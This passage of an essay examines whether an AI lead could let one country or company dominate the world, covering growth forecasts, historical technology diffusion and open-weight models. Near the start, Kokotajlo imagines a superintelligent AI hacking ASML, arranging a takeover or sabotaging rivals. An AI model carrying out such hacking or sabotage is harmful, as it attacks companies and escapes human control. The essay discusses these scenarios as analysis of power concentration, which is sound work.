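Kokotajlo thought Davidson had made dominance look too hard. In the comments on the essay, he argued that even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world if it had a large enough head start in AI and nobody attacked or blockaded it. He wrote that a lead of years would definitely be enough and that a lead of months might be.

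His reason, as in 2019, was that copying happens at human speed, so a new product would be obsolete by the time engineers elsewhere had worked out how to make it.

Davidson saw no reason why AI should speed up invention more than copying, since copiers start with extra clues. It turned out that Davidson was assuming the followers would also have powerful AI, either their own or bought from the leader, while Kokotajlo was assuming that for some months only the leader would have superintelligence. Davidson then conceded that if AI were improving fast enough, a six-month lead might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times faster. In that case, German companies using Chinese AI six months behind the frontier might well be too slow to copy American products.

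They still disagreed about what would happen next. Davidson expected improvements in software to run out before robots had transformed the economy, so followers could get AI about as good as the leader's and then have several years to catch up in industry. Kokotajlo expected the two stages to overlap. He imagined that Israel had superintelligence and the United States was six months away from it. In this scenario, Israel sells software, films and new drugs to the whole world, spends the income on minerals, and already has factories full of advanced robots when the Americans begin converting theirs. He withdrew an earlier version in which the United States had more than ten times Israel's computing power, because the Americans would catch up too quickly.

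The case requires very fast industrial growth. A country with 1 per cent of world output would have to grow about 99-fold, or between six and seven doublings, to match the rest of the world combined. To do this in six months, its industry would have to double about every four weeks.

It would also need help from companies abroad. Davidson pointed out that ASML could refuse a poor offer, wait six months and deal with the follower instead. Kokotajlo replied that a superintelligent AI could hack ASML, arrange a takeover or hire away its staff and suppliers. Davidson thought this would take many months, since much of ASML's knowledge is on offline computers or in people's heads. But he granted that ASML would lose its best bargaining position if the leader could sabotage every rival project for years. Such sabotage would be an act of aggression, which the economic route was supposed to make unnecessary.

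### How much depends on explosive growth

Davidson's argument needs growth to accelerate far more than most economists expect. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI experts and others about the American economy. The median economist expected growth of 2.5 per cent a year in both the late 2020s and the late 2040s. Respondents also forecast growth in a scenario where, by 2030, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably. Even then, the median forecast for the late 2040s was 3.5 per cent among economists and 5.3 per cent among AI experts. Economists often cited the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity, and also mentioned ageing populations and shortages of energy and chips.

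With Davidson's 14-year lead, the ratio between the two economies' sizes depends heavily on the growth rate. The ratios below apply once both economies have grown at the stated rate for at least 14 years.

| Growth per year | Leader's output as a multiple of the follower's |
|---|---|
| 3% (Davidson's starting point) | 1.5 |
| 3.5% (economists, rapid AI progress) | 1.6 |
| 5.3% (AI experts, rapid AI progress) | 2.1 |
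| 15% | 7.1 |
| 41% (doubling every two years) | 128 |

At the rates in the survey, the leader gains a little, but no economy outgrows the rest of the world. A growing ratio between the leader and the others is enough for the decentralisation paradox, though this version of the argument predicts far more.

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that standard economic theory allows explosive growth. They consider it extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, partly because people may spend their extra income on things that AI cannot fully produce. Moll and Andrew Ho have bet $240,000 against explosive growth, with $60,000 staked on the other side by the philosopher William MacAskill and two others (*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, 2026). MacAskill's side wins if American output per person rises at least 15 per cent above its previous peak within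 a year by the end of 2033. The bet favours his side if the chance of this is above 20 per cent.

Economic models differ on how much AI could speed up growth. In a model described in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can exceed 20 per cent once AI does only 30 per cent of economically useful tasks. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts two other lines of work. In Jones and Tonetti's, slowly improving tasks hold back everything else. In a newer model by Davidson and others, growth can still explode if automation spreads fast enough.

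These forecasts are also about GDP, which includes services as well as physical goods. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, measured physical production instead. He used official tables of what 402 American industries buy from one another to calculate that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year with no new technology. Human services such as babysitting would become relatively expensive and might take up much of people's spending, but that would not stop robots from building more factories. A country could therefore gain an enormous industrial and military advantage while its GDP grew much more slowly than its physical output.

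Binder's result also means that a leader could get far ahead without superexponential growth. His automated economy doubles at a steady rate, so two automated economies keep the same relative size. But with yearly doubling, a country that automates two years before the rest ends up with four times the production it would have had by starting when they did. If the others' production stayed flat, a country with a quarter of the world's industry would match all of them combined after about 19 months. Once they automated too, it would keep its half, but its share would stop growing. The real head start would have to be longer, because few robots exist today and Binder expects total production to take several years to double the first time.

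## The case that technology spreads too fast for one actor to dominate

Technological leaders have found it hard to keep their discoveries to themselves. Britain, the first industrial country, banned the export of its machines but could not stop them leaving. The United States lost its monopoly on nuclear weapons after four years. Japan, South Korea and China closed much of the gap with richer countries by using technology developed elsewhere. People who doubt that AI will produce a runaway leader often cite this record. Davidson found the possibility of copying the most convincing objection to his own argument.

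### Britain's ban on exporting machines

An act of 1718 made it illegal to recruit British craftsmen for work abroad. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) lists later statutes that covered textile machinery, metalworking tools, and equipment for making paper, glass and pottery, as well as one in 1799 that covered the recruitment of coal miners. A notice in The Gazette, the government's official newspaper, warned that the ban included models and plans of machines. Another set a fine of £100 for any ship's captain who knowingly carried banned tools.

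Foreign governments were already recruiting. ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer* describes how John Holker, a Catholic born near Manchester, spent decades helping the French government obtain English tools and hire English workmen. Others left on their own. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, sailed to the United States in 1789 and rebuilt the mill's spinning machinery from memory in Rhode Island. Jeremy also found an 1817 letter by Samuel Mearbeck, who had taken his cutlery tools to Boston. When customs officers there asked how he had left England without swearing a false oath, he answered with a quotation to the effect that whoever demands an oath is responsible for it, and they laughed.

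Machines were harder to hide than skills, but smugglers got them out too. They loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance against discovery, according to *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a summary of Jeremy's research. The ban also hurt the people it was meant to protect. In an 1826 debate recorded in Hansard's *Exportation of Machinery*, a member of Parliament complained that British machine-makers had been unable to fill orders worth £20,000. He said skilled workers were emigrating to build abroad the machines they could not sell from home.

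Parliament lifted the ban on emigration in 1824 and the ban on exporting machinery in 1843. In Jeremy's view, the policy had by then become contradictory and impossible to enforce. Even emigrants who kept close ties with Britain spread its technology. *The emigration of British lacemakers to continental Europe (1816–1860s)* (Bensimon, 2019) describes hundreds of lacemakers from the English Midlands who moved to northern France, where they could sell without paying duties. They kept buying their machines and thread from Britain.

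German coal output rose from an eighth of Britain's in 1820 to a third in 1870, but Britain was still the leading industrial country then, almost a century after Parliament banned the export of cotton machinery. The bans did not preserve Britain's monopoly, but competitors needed two generations to become serious rivals. At 10 to 100 times the speed of the Industrial Revolution, the range Christiano gives, 60 years of catching up would take six years at the low end and about seven months at the high end, provided that copying speeds up as much as invention.

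### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had thought the Soviets might need 20 years. In the summer of 1949, the CIA considered 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

Espionage was part of the reason. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist working at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and their first bomb was close to a copy of it. The historian David Holloway estimated in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that without this intelligence the Soviet Union could still have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952, which means spying saved perhaps two or three years. Soviet scientists and engineers still had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium themselves.

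The United States also gave some help openly. In August 1945 it published the Smyth Report, an official account of how the project had been organised and which methods had worked. The bombing of Hiroshima had already shown other governments that such a weapon was possible. A follower that knows a problem can be solved takes less risk in funding its own attempt than the leader did.

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years, but this did not give it control of the world. It had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later. In June 1948 the Soviet Union, which had none, blockaded West Berlin and kept up the blockade for almost a year. This is good evidence that a lead in one weapon need not be decisive, but weaker evidence that no lead could be, because American leaders also chose not to start a preventive war. A different government, or one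 with thousands of bombs, might have acted differently.

The spread of nuclear weapons after 1949 fits the diffusion argument less well. Britain tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964, but eight decades after Hiroshima only nine countries have nuclear weapons. The basic physics is in textbooks, but the scarcity of enriched uranium and plutonium keeps most countries from using it. Both are difficult to make, and the existing nuclear powers have worked to stop others from making them.

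### How Japan, South Korea and China caught up

The economist Angus Maddison's estimates of income per person show how far a follower can get in a few decades.

| Income per person as a share of the American level | 1950 | 1973 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 20% | 69% | 73% |
| South Korea | 9% | 17% | 63% |
| China | 5% | 5% | 22% |

Japanese companies improved the technology they copied. Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, reports that about two-thirds of their research went into improving production processes, while American companies concentrated on new products. Japanese engineers redesigned colour televisions and video recorders, both Western inventions, to make them cheaper and more durable. By 1980 Japanese car workers were 17 per cent more productive than American ones.

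South Korean companies bought licences and hired people who had worked abroad. In 1983 Samsung developed a memory chip from a design it had licensed from the American company Micron. Nine years later it became the first company to develop a chip with a thousand times the capacity. In the mid-2000s China used the size of its market to get foreign companies to share their technology with Chinese manufacturers in return for high-speed train contracts. The Chinese manufacturers soon built trains of their own.

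Catching up got harder as countries approached the technological frontier. In the table, Japan gained 49 percentage points on the United States in 23 years and then only four in the next 35. Frey's explanation is that copying an established technology rewards coordination between government, banks and large companies, while finding the next one rewards experiments by many independent firms. Western Europe slowed down in the 1970s, once it had adopted all the American methods it could. Japan remained strong in hardware as profits moved to software. The Soviet Union, which had copied the atomic bomb in four years, never caught up in computing, even after it built a city near Moscow to rival Silicon Valley.

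Past reversals count against the idea of a permanent leader. The economist Paul Samuelson once expected the Soviet economy to overtake the American one, and the 1979 bestseller *Japan as Number One* warned of Japan's growing edge in computers. Neither country stayed on its projected course.

During the Cold War, the United States opened its markets to Japan and South Korea because it wanted its allies to be strong, but it restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet Union. The fastest catch-up growth of the twentieth century mostly happened with the leading country's consent.

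### How technology gets out

In the three cases, technology spreads through six channels: trade, the movement of workers, publication, the copying of bought goods, spying, and the knowledge that something can be done. A leader that wants to hoard its technology, as in Kokotajlo's model, has to control most of them at once. Closing one channel can also increase the spread through another, as Britain found when machine-makers who could not export their machines emigrated instead. The knowledge that something can be done is the hardest to contain, because a company cannot sell a product, or a government threaten anyone with a weapon, without revealing that it exists.

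Technical information is also crossing borders faster. Patents cite the earlier inventions they build on, so the delay before a foreign inventor first cites a patent roughly indicates how quickly knowledge travels. The *World Intellectual Property Report 2026*, from WIPO, the United Nations agency for patents and copyright, finds that this delay has halved in 50 years. In 1988 international citations took 12 per cent longer to appear than domestic ones, and by 2020 the difference had almost vanished.

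But some countries can do far more with the information than others, so open knowledge can help a leader more than it helps the people who produced it. According to WIPO, American inventors reuse 70 per cent of the new combinations of technology that originate in China within five years, whereas Chinese inventors reuse less than 5 per cent of American ones in that time. India takes an average of 11 years to build on its own breakthroughs, while the United States takes three years to build on the same ones.

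### Conquest came before catch-up

The long record of diffusion looks much less reassuring when we consider the countries that industrial powers conquered. The historian Daniel Headrick estimated in *The Tools of Empire* (1981) that Europeans occupied or controlled 35 per cent of the world's land in 1800 and 84 per cent in 1914, counting former colonies. Industrial technology eventually reached most other countries, but many had lost their independence by then.

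Many of the African forces that European armies defeated in the late nineteenth century had guns, since European merchants had sold muskets in Africa for centuries. But these older guns were of little use against the repeating rifles and machine guns that European armies had by then. In 1890 the colonial powers agreed in Brussels to keep modern rifles out of most of the continent. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British-led army lost fewer than 50 men and killed more than 10,000.

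The spread of technology could still protect a country from conquest if it came early enough. Ethiopia bought large numbers of modern rifles from European suppliers, including Italy, and defeated an Italian invasion at Adwa in 1896. Japan began to industrialise while still independent and later became a colonial power.

No single country ruled the world in this period, because there were several industrial powers. Kokotajlo thought any of the great powers of 1910 could have taken over all of Africa, Asia and South America if the others had not resisted. Their rivalry did little for the people they ruled. When the powers met in Berlin in 1884 to settle the rules for claiming African territory, no African government took part. If two or three AI leaders held one another back in the same way, nobody would dominate the world, but most countries and companies might still have little say in what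 happened to them.

### Earlier arrival, wider gaps in use

The closest historical parallel to the decentralisation paradox is the spread of technologies between countries. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them on average 45 years after their invention, though newer technologies spread faster. Differences in adoption accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person.

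Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, separated when a technology arrives in a country from how much the country then uses it. They used data on 25 technologies, from the spinning machinery of 1779 to the internet, in 139 countries. For each country they plotted a measure such as telephone lines relative to the size of the economy. The curves have much the same shape everywhere, rising steeply at first and then flattening. Late arrival moves the whole curve to the right, and the size of that shift gives the adoption lag. The intensity of use is measured by how far down the curve is shifted, since it stays lower in countries that use the technology less, even after many years. Because the method accounts for income, low intensity means that a country uses less of a technology than its income alone would predict.

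They then compared 17 rich countries with the rest of the world. They call this group Western, although it includes Japan. The values below come from their fitted trends.

| Year of invention | Adoption lag, Western countries | Adoption lag, other countries | Intensity of use in other countries, as a share of the Western level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 55% |
| 1900 | 20 years | 34 years | 37% |
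| 1983 | 11 years | 14 years | 24% |

The extra delay before new technologies reached countries outside the West shrank from 42 years to about three. Over the same period, those countries' use of new technologies relative to the West fell by more than half. From 1820 to 2000, income per person rose about 18-fold in Western countries and almost fivefold elsewhere, so the ratio between them nearly quadrupled, from 1.9 to 7.2.

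Comin and Mestieri put their two trends into a model of economic growth to see how much of this came from technology. The model produced about three-quarters of the actual widening. When they kept the difference in intensity at its pre-industrial level and let only the lags change, the income ratio in 2000 was almost the same as in 1820. In the model, late arrival explained about half of the nineteenth-century divergence, and lower intensity explained why incomes kept diverging in the twentieth.

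The estimates depend on assuming that the curves bend the same way in every country. When the two economists dropped this assumption, the gap in intensity widened slightly faster. They could date a technology's arrival precisely enough for only about 65 per cent of their country-technology pairs. The paper does not explain why intensity diverged, but in slides with the same title, Comin and Mestieri (2014) suggested a vicious circle in which people learn to use a technology well mainly by using it. Countries that started early and used machines heavily would then find the next machines easier to use.

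*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, found that countries converged by about 4 per cent a year in their use of a typical technology, which would halve the gap in roughly 17 years. Both this finding and the earlier results can be true, because latecomers narrow the gap in the use of any particular technology, but with newer technologies they level off further below the leaders.

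There are signs that the trend has turned, but the figures behind them mostly measure access, which had been improving all along. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the data to 31 technologies and again found divergence for inventions made before 1990. For later inventions, the intensity of use in developing countries rose relative to rich ones by about 1.2 per cent for each later year of invention, which WIPO presents as a historic reversal. However, these later inventions are three generations of mobile networks, and the data count everyone who lives within reach of a signal, whether or not they use it.

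This history supports the claim that equal access does not produce equal capability. It gives less support to the idea of a single winner, because the countries that pulled ahead were a group of 17 that shared technology with one another.

### AI as a normal technology

Some scholars think AI will follow the slow pattern of earlier general-purpose technologies such as steam power, electricity and computing, which improve work in many industries. On this view, what matters is how quickly people put AI to use, and a few months' lead in building models has little effect on that.

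In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argued that the country that rises is the one that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely through its economy, usually over several decades. This contradicts the common belief that a country rises by dominating a new industry and collecting monopoly profits. Germany led the world in chemicals before 1914, but the United States overtook Britain because it spread new machine-making methods across more industries and trained many ordinary mechanical engineers to use them. Japan later took the lead in consumer electronics and important parts of the chip industry, but it did not overtake the United States, whose companies used computers more widely.

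Ding's theory counts against a sudden takeover by the first laboratory to build a powerful model, but it does not predict equality. It explains how one country pulls ahead of others that have access to the same inventions. As in Comin and Mestieri's results, the advantage comes from using a technology widely.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products each have their own speed limit. They count electricity as a normal technology too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. Factory owners who bought electric motors gained little until they redesigned their buildings and working methods around them, which took about 40 years. In medicine and other dangerous fields, safety rules slow adoption further. The essay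 cites an August 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, although it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

Slow adoption would help followers. Suppose it takes ten years to reorganise an economy around AI, and the leader's models are four months ahead. A follower that adopts AI at the same speed finishes four months after the leader. One that needs only nine years finishes eight months before the leader, even though its models were worse throughout.

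AI use and ability have both grown a great deal since the 2024 survey. More capable models do not by themselves refute Narayanan and Kapoor, whose argument is about the gap between what AI can do and what people do with it. But AI needs less new equipment than electricity did, because it reaches users through computers and phones they already own. When ChatGPT appeared in 2022, more than 70 per cent of its traffic came from the United States. Within a month, the American share was about 25 per cent, according to Fink and colleagues. Reorganising a company takes longer than opening a website, however, so this quick spread is weak evidence of how soon companies will change the way they work.

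A more serious difficulty is that a leader may not need its whole economy to adopt AI. The Manhattan Project changed the balance of power long before nuclear technology affected ordinary industry. An AI company can use a new model in its own research on the day training finishes, without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt it, and an intelligence agency can use one to break into computers. Slow adoption is therefore a strong argument against rapid economic dominance, but a much weaker one against dominance by an actor whose advantage comes from a few uses it controls.

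### Which conditions of past diffusion hold for AI

Technological leaders usually had a strong reason to sell their technology, and Davidson argued that AI companies still do. A government that banned these sales would encourage other countries to develop their own suppliers, as Britain did.

Past buyers also got the machine itself. A mill owner could take a spinning frame apart, while a customer who uses a closed AI model over the internet receives only its answers, and the company that owns the model can withdraw access at any time. Open-weight models partly restore the earlier arrangement, and competitors can learn something from a closed model's output, but selling AI still transfers less of the technology than selling machinery did.

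Skilled people carry know-how between AI companies, much as mechanics once carried it between countries. Technology can still largely spread this way, though Frey points out that non-compete contracts slow the movement of staff in the United States. The knowledge that something can be done is even harder to contain, as long as laboratories announce what their models achieve. Rivals can't learn this from an unreleased model unless its results become public.

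Followers need materials and equipment as well as knowledge. Coal and iron were available in many countries, so industrial machines could spread widely, while the difficulty of making plutonium kept the number of nuclear powers small. Frontier AI lies somewhere in between. Models need large numbers of specialised chips, and Frey put the American company Nvidia's share of the graphics processors used to train them at about 92 per cent in 2025. A country that cannot buy enough of these chips may be unable to build a model even if it knows how one works. This dependence also makes the leader's consent more important. American allies can expect to buy chips as Japan and South Korea once bought technology, while China faces export controls.

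Finally, followers need enough time to catch up before the leader uses its advantage. Germany had decades to learn from Britain, and the Soviet Union had four years when the United States held few bombs and chose not to attack. Much of Africa had too little time. AI could shorten the time if it speeds up invention more than copying, or if a leader can turn a brief advantage into lasting control. Past technologies give little guidance on the first possibility, because none could do the research needed to improve itself.

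## The case that open models and wide access keep power balanced

People who want strong AI to be widely available argue that a leader's power depends on others having no alternative, and that a good model anyone can download gives them one, even if it is somewhat worse. They seldom promise that everyone will catch up with the leader. Mark Zuckerberg made this case for Meta in a July 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, writing that open models would stop power from concentrating in a few companies. He added that if everyone had models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions could use their greater computing power to hold off malicious users.

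Meta had its own reasons to favour open models, since it earned its money from advertising and did not want to depend on a competitor's model. A year later Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released, so the supply of open models depends partly on companies that can change their release policies.

### A ceiling on prices

Anyone may host an open-weight model and charge for its use, so hosts compete with one another. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, counted 27 hosts in early 2025 and 90 by the end of the year, with more than 20 of them offering some of the same models. Competition pushes the price towards the cost of running the model, and the seller of a closed model has to persuade customers that its extra quality is worth the higher price.

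Open models restrain a leader less as its lead grows. Suppose an open model does a job for $10, and a closed model does it better by an amount worth $15 to the customer. The closed model's owner can charge at most $25. If the closed model improves until the difference is worth $500, that limit rises to $510.

There is little sign that new competitors make companies cut the prices of models they already sell. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 list prices and found that between January 2025 and July 2026 the typical model's own price fell by only about 7 per cent a year. Existing prices hardly moved even in February 2025, the month after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its open model R1. Customers got more for their money mainly because new models, open and closed, offered more ability at a similar price. Zhu had no data on private discounts, which large customers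 may have negotiated.

Pressure on prices became more visible in the summer of 2026. Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* reports that Meta, SpaceX and Moonshot released cheap new models within eight days. OpenAI cut the price of its Luna model by 80 per cent. A blog post, *the summer of open weights*, attributes OpenAI's cut to efficiency gains and spare data-centre capacity, and adds that Anthropic had no spare capacity and was renting it from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month. If that is right, pricing power had shifted to the companies that owned the data centres.

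### A fallback that nobody can withdraw

An open model can help even a customer who never uses it. For example, a hospital group might value a closed model at $1 million a year and an open model, run on its own computers, at $700,000 after costs. With the open model available, failing to reach a deal for the closed one would cost the group $300,000 rather than the full $1 million. If buyer and seller split the gain from a deal equally, and serving the group costs the seller almost nothing, the price drops from $500,000 to $150,000. The group can use the same leverage to ask for better privacy terms.

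Downloading a model also protects a user from being cut off by its supplier, because no company can block access to weights the user already has. In July 2024, OpenAI blocked access to its models from China, and Chinese AI companies offered free usage to the developers affected.

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) applies this reasoning to governments. It cites the Pentagon's demand to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic's refusal to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Grogan concludes that open weights give a government more control than a contract does, because the government no longer depends on the supplier's policies or finances.

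This is an awkward example for anyone who supports open models as a check on power. Anthropic's refusal was itself a check on the most powerful government in the world, and open weights would have let the government avoid it. Because nobody can withdraw open weights, they protect a small country from a large company, but they also let a large state ignore a company's objections.

The downloaded copy also does not improve on its own. Its owner can adapt it, but has to wait for another release or train a successor to keep up with a leader that is still improving.

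### Many developers

Outside developers who have a model's weights can adapt it to a language or trade that its maker ignored. Researchers can study its internal workings, which customers of a closed model never see. A bank or ministry can use it to search its own software for flaws without sending the code to another company. Supporters hope that thousands of such users will find more problems and more defences than one laboratory would.

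Open-source software has a mixed record on this. Anyone could read the code of OpenSSL, a program that protected much of the internet's traffic, but a serious flaw called Heartbleed went unnoticed for two years until researchers reported it in 2014. Open code is of limited use unless somebody has the time and money to inspect it. Weights are also harder to check than code, because they are billions of numbers with no explanation attached. A published defence also helps the leader as much as anyone else, although that matters less if the aim is to make everyone harder to attack.

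### The falling cost of a fixed level of ability

Whatever the leader's model can do today will soon be cheap. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of research by Epoch AI, reports that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a set of doctoral-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

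The price of a given level of AI ability falls fastest just after that level first appears, at a rate of 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors match it.

Other estimates of the price decline are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of test performance falls five- to tenfold a year. Without the effects of cheaper hardware and stronger competition, the fall is about threefold, which suggests that better algorithms account for much of the decline. Zhu's estimates show a slower fall than a search for the cheapest models would, because they include models of every quality, even expensive ones. They use the price per token, the fragment of text companies charge for.

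| Source | What it tracks | Fall in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | Lowest cost of reaching a given test score | 13-fold |
| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of running a model at a given level of test performance | 5- to 10-fold |
| Zhu | List price per token at constant ability | 1.7-fold (about 40%) |
| Zhu | List price of the same model over time | 1.07-fold (about 7%) |

Zhu's 40 per cent figure is uncertain, with a plausible range of about 10 to 59 per cent. The index did not fall between January and July 2026. Zhu also could not establish that the price of a completed task had fallen, because a cheaper model may use more tokens to finish the same job. The data cover too few of the cheapest models to test Epoch AI's result.

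Even the fastest of these cost declines increases what users can do without necessarily improving a follower's position relative to the leader. If one user has $1 million to spend on AI and another has $1 billion, a 13-fold fall in cost lets each do 13 times as much, but the richer user can still do a thousand times as much as the poorer one.

The economist Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models threaten the leading companies less than they seem to, partly because those companies' own models are getting cheaper too. For example, OpenAI made both o3 and Luna, so customers who wanted a lower price did not have to leave OpenAI.

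Cheap AI does prevent a company from relying on past success. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. A company that stopped improving its models would soon be selling something its customers could run at home. This pressure keeps the market competitive, but it makes the leader move faster rather than holding it back.

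### How buyers and investors respond

Demirer and colleagues used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch between hundreds of models, and from Microsoft's cloud service. In 2025 open models cost about 90 per cent less than closed ones with similar test scores, but they never processed more than 30 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens. Open models' share rose until August and then declined. This suggests that customers don't treat open and closed models as interchangeable, because such a large difference in price would then leave the closed ones with few customers.

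Price mattered more between hosts of the same model, where a host that cut its price by 10 per cent could expect slightly more than 10 per cent extra usage. When Anthropic released a new Sonnet model, it mostly took users from older ones, so many customers apparently saw other companies' products as poor substitutes. Some of the researchers worked for Microsoft and Amazon, which rent out both kinds of model.

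The balance on OpenRouter had changed a great deal by 2026. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, a post on the venture investor Tomasz Tunguz's blog, reports that open-weight models accounted for 69.1 per cent of tokens and closed models for 30.9 per cent. This is by far the best evidence that developers will move to open models in large numbers. But open models' tokens are cheap, so their share of spending is smaller. If their tokens still cost a tenth as much as closed models' tokens, open models received only about 18 per cent of the money. OpenRouter's users can also switch models unusually easily, so they may not be typical of companies in general.

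Download counts are weaker evidence. Meta announced in 2024 that its Llama models had nearly 350 million downloads, but that number includes repeat downloads and models that nobody went on to use. Meta also had an interest in making Llama look like the standard choice.

Investors seem to react differently to open and closed model releases. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) tracked US government bond yields around 47 releases between late 2022 and 2025. By 15 trading days after a closed release, the 30-year yield had fallen by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points relative to its trend, while after an open release it had risen by 0.11 to 0.15 points. Neither the model's performance nor its country of origin consistently explained the difference.

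Long-term yields can rise when people expect either faster growth or catastrophe, because both give them less reason to save. Yields can also rise if more companies borrow to invest in AI, as they might when anyone can build on a new model. Björkegren, who advises a Microsoft research institute, does not rule out any of these explanations, or the possibility that release dates coincided with other news. The rise after open releases is also statistically less certain than the fall after closed ones. The result suggests that investors think openness matters for the economy, but it is not evidence that they expect openness to spread power.

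### Has the model become a commodity?

Grogan argues that by early 2026 AI models had become commodities, products like wheat that buyers choose almost entirely on price because one seller's is as good as another's. On this view, the paradox doesn't arise, because anyone can obtain a model nearly as good as the best and no technical lead lasts. The money goes to companies with private data, trusted relationships and software built around the model.

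The first of the argument's several premises is that open models have caught up. In December 2026 the best of them was still about three months behind on Raschka's index, but open models had become good enough for a lot of paid work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the programming and other tasks that Anthropic's customers were paying for. They thought this had not been true of DeepSeek's R1.

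Grogan also claims that huge spending on training brings no durable advantage, and relies heavily on R1's reported training cost of under $6 million. That figure comes from DeepSeek's report on V3, the model it built R1 from. It covers V3's final training run, at an assumed chip rental price, and leaves out the earlier research and experiments. It therefore shows that a skilled team can train a strong model cheaply once it knows how, but not how much it costs to learn how. Leading companies still act as if the spending is necessary. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that paid for serving customers, which a commodity producer would also have to do.

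A third premise is that customers can replace one model with another in an afternoon. Many have the technical ability to do this, and the most popular models on OpenRouter change every few months. But Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of firms used a single model in any given month, and most of the rest used one model for over 90 per cent of their work.

If models were already commodities, their makers should also find it hard to charge more for slightly better ones. By Grogan's figures, Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $9 billion at the end of 2025. Cloutier and colleagues put it above $65 billion by August 2026. Over the same period, open models became useful for much of the same work. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* calculated in May that Anthropic earned about $14 million per employee and OpenAI $6.5 million, more than any other large technology company. Revenue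 is not profit, and oil companies earn a great deal from a commodity. But customers were still paying for the best models when they could have had something similar for a tenth of the price.

The commodity view therefore describes older and easier uses of AI quite well but the frontier badly. Grogan also predicts a permanent split between commercial AI and secret national-security AI, trained on different data and with abilities the public cannot see. That prediction undermines the reassuring side of Grogan's paper, because models could be commodities for every business while a state held something far better.

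### Buterin's case for compulsory diffusion

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is one of the best-known supporters of decentralised technology, but he does not expect it to win by default. He starts his December 2025 essay *Balance of power* by observing that people fear big government, big business and the mob, but also benefit from each of them. Earlier societies could live with this, he argues, because none of the three could easily grow without limit.

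Economies of scale have always favoured the largest companies, because a company with twice its rival's resources can make more than twice the progress. Davidson's argument about countries relies on the same effect.

In Buterin's account, two forces used to limit the concentration of power. Large organisations were inefficient because their departments quarrelled, messages travelled slowly and distant offices were hard to supervise. Their knowledge also spread to others through job changes, reverse engineering and trade.

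He thinks both forces have weakened. Automation lets a few people run a very large operation, so size causes less confusion. A company can also now sell access to its technology around the world without giving buyers any way to study or change it. The company keeps control of its products, even though ideas may spread faster than ever over the internet.

This restates the decentralisation paradox, which Buterin accepts. Grogan denies that there is a lasting lead, but Buterin thinks there will be one unless somebody acts, and he proposes making diffusion compulsory. Davidson, by contrast, expected AI to spread unless a government blocked it. Buterin and Davidson are partly talking about different things, because selling a robot spreads its use but may not teach the buyer to make one.

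Buterin also describes how an organisation can be large without being dangerous. His example is Lido, a service that handles roughly a quarter of the currency people lock up to secure Ethereum. It worries him less than a single company of that size would, because many separate operators do the work and its users have some power to resist its decisions. He wants projects to plan how they will share control as carefully as they plan how they will make money.

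He recognises that spreading powerful technology also spreads the ability to do harm, which is the main reason others want to restrict who has the technology. His answer, which he calls d/acc, is to speed up technologies that favour defence and make them available to everyone. People who feel safe then have less reason to want one power in charge of everything.

### Would his tools reach frontier AI?

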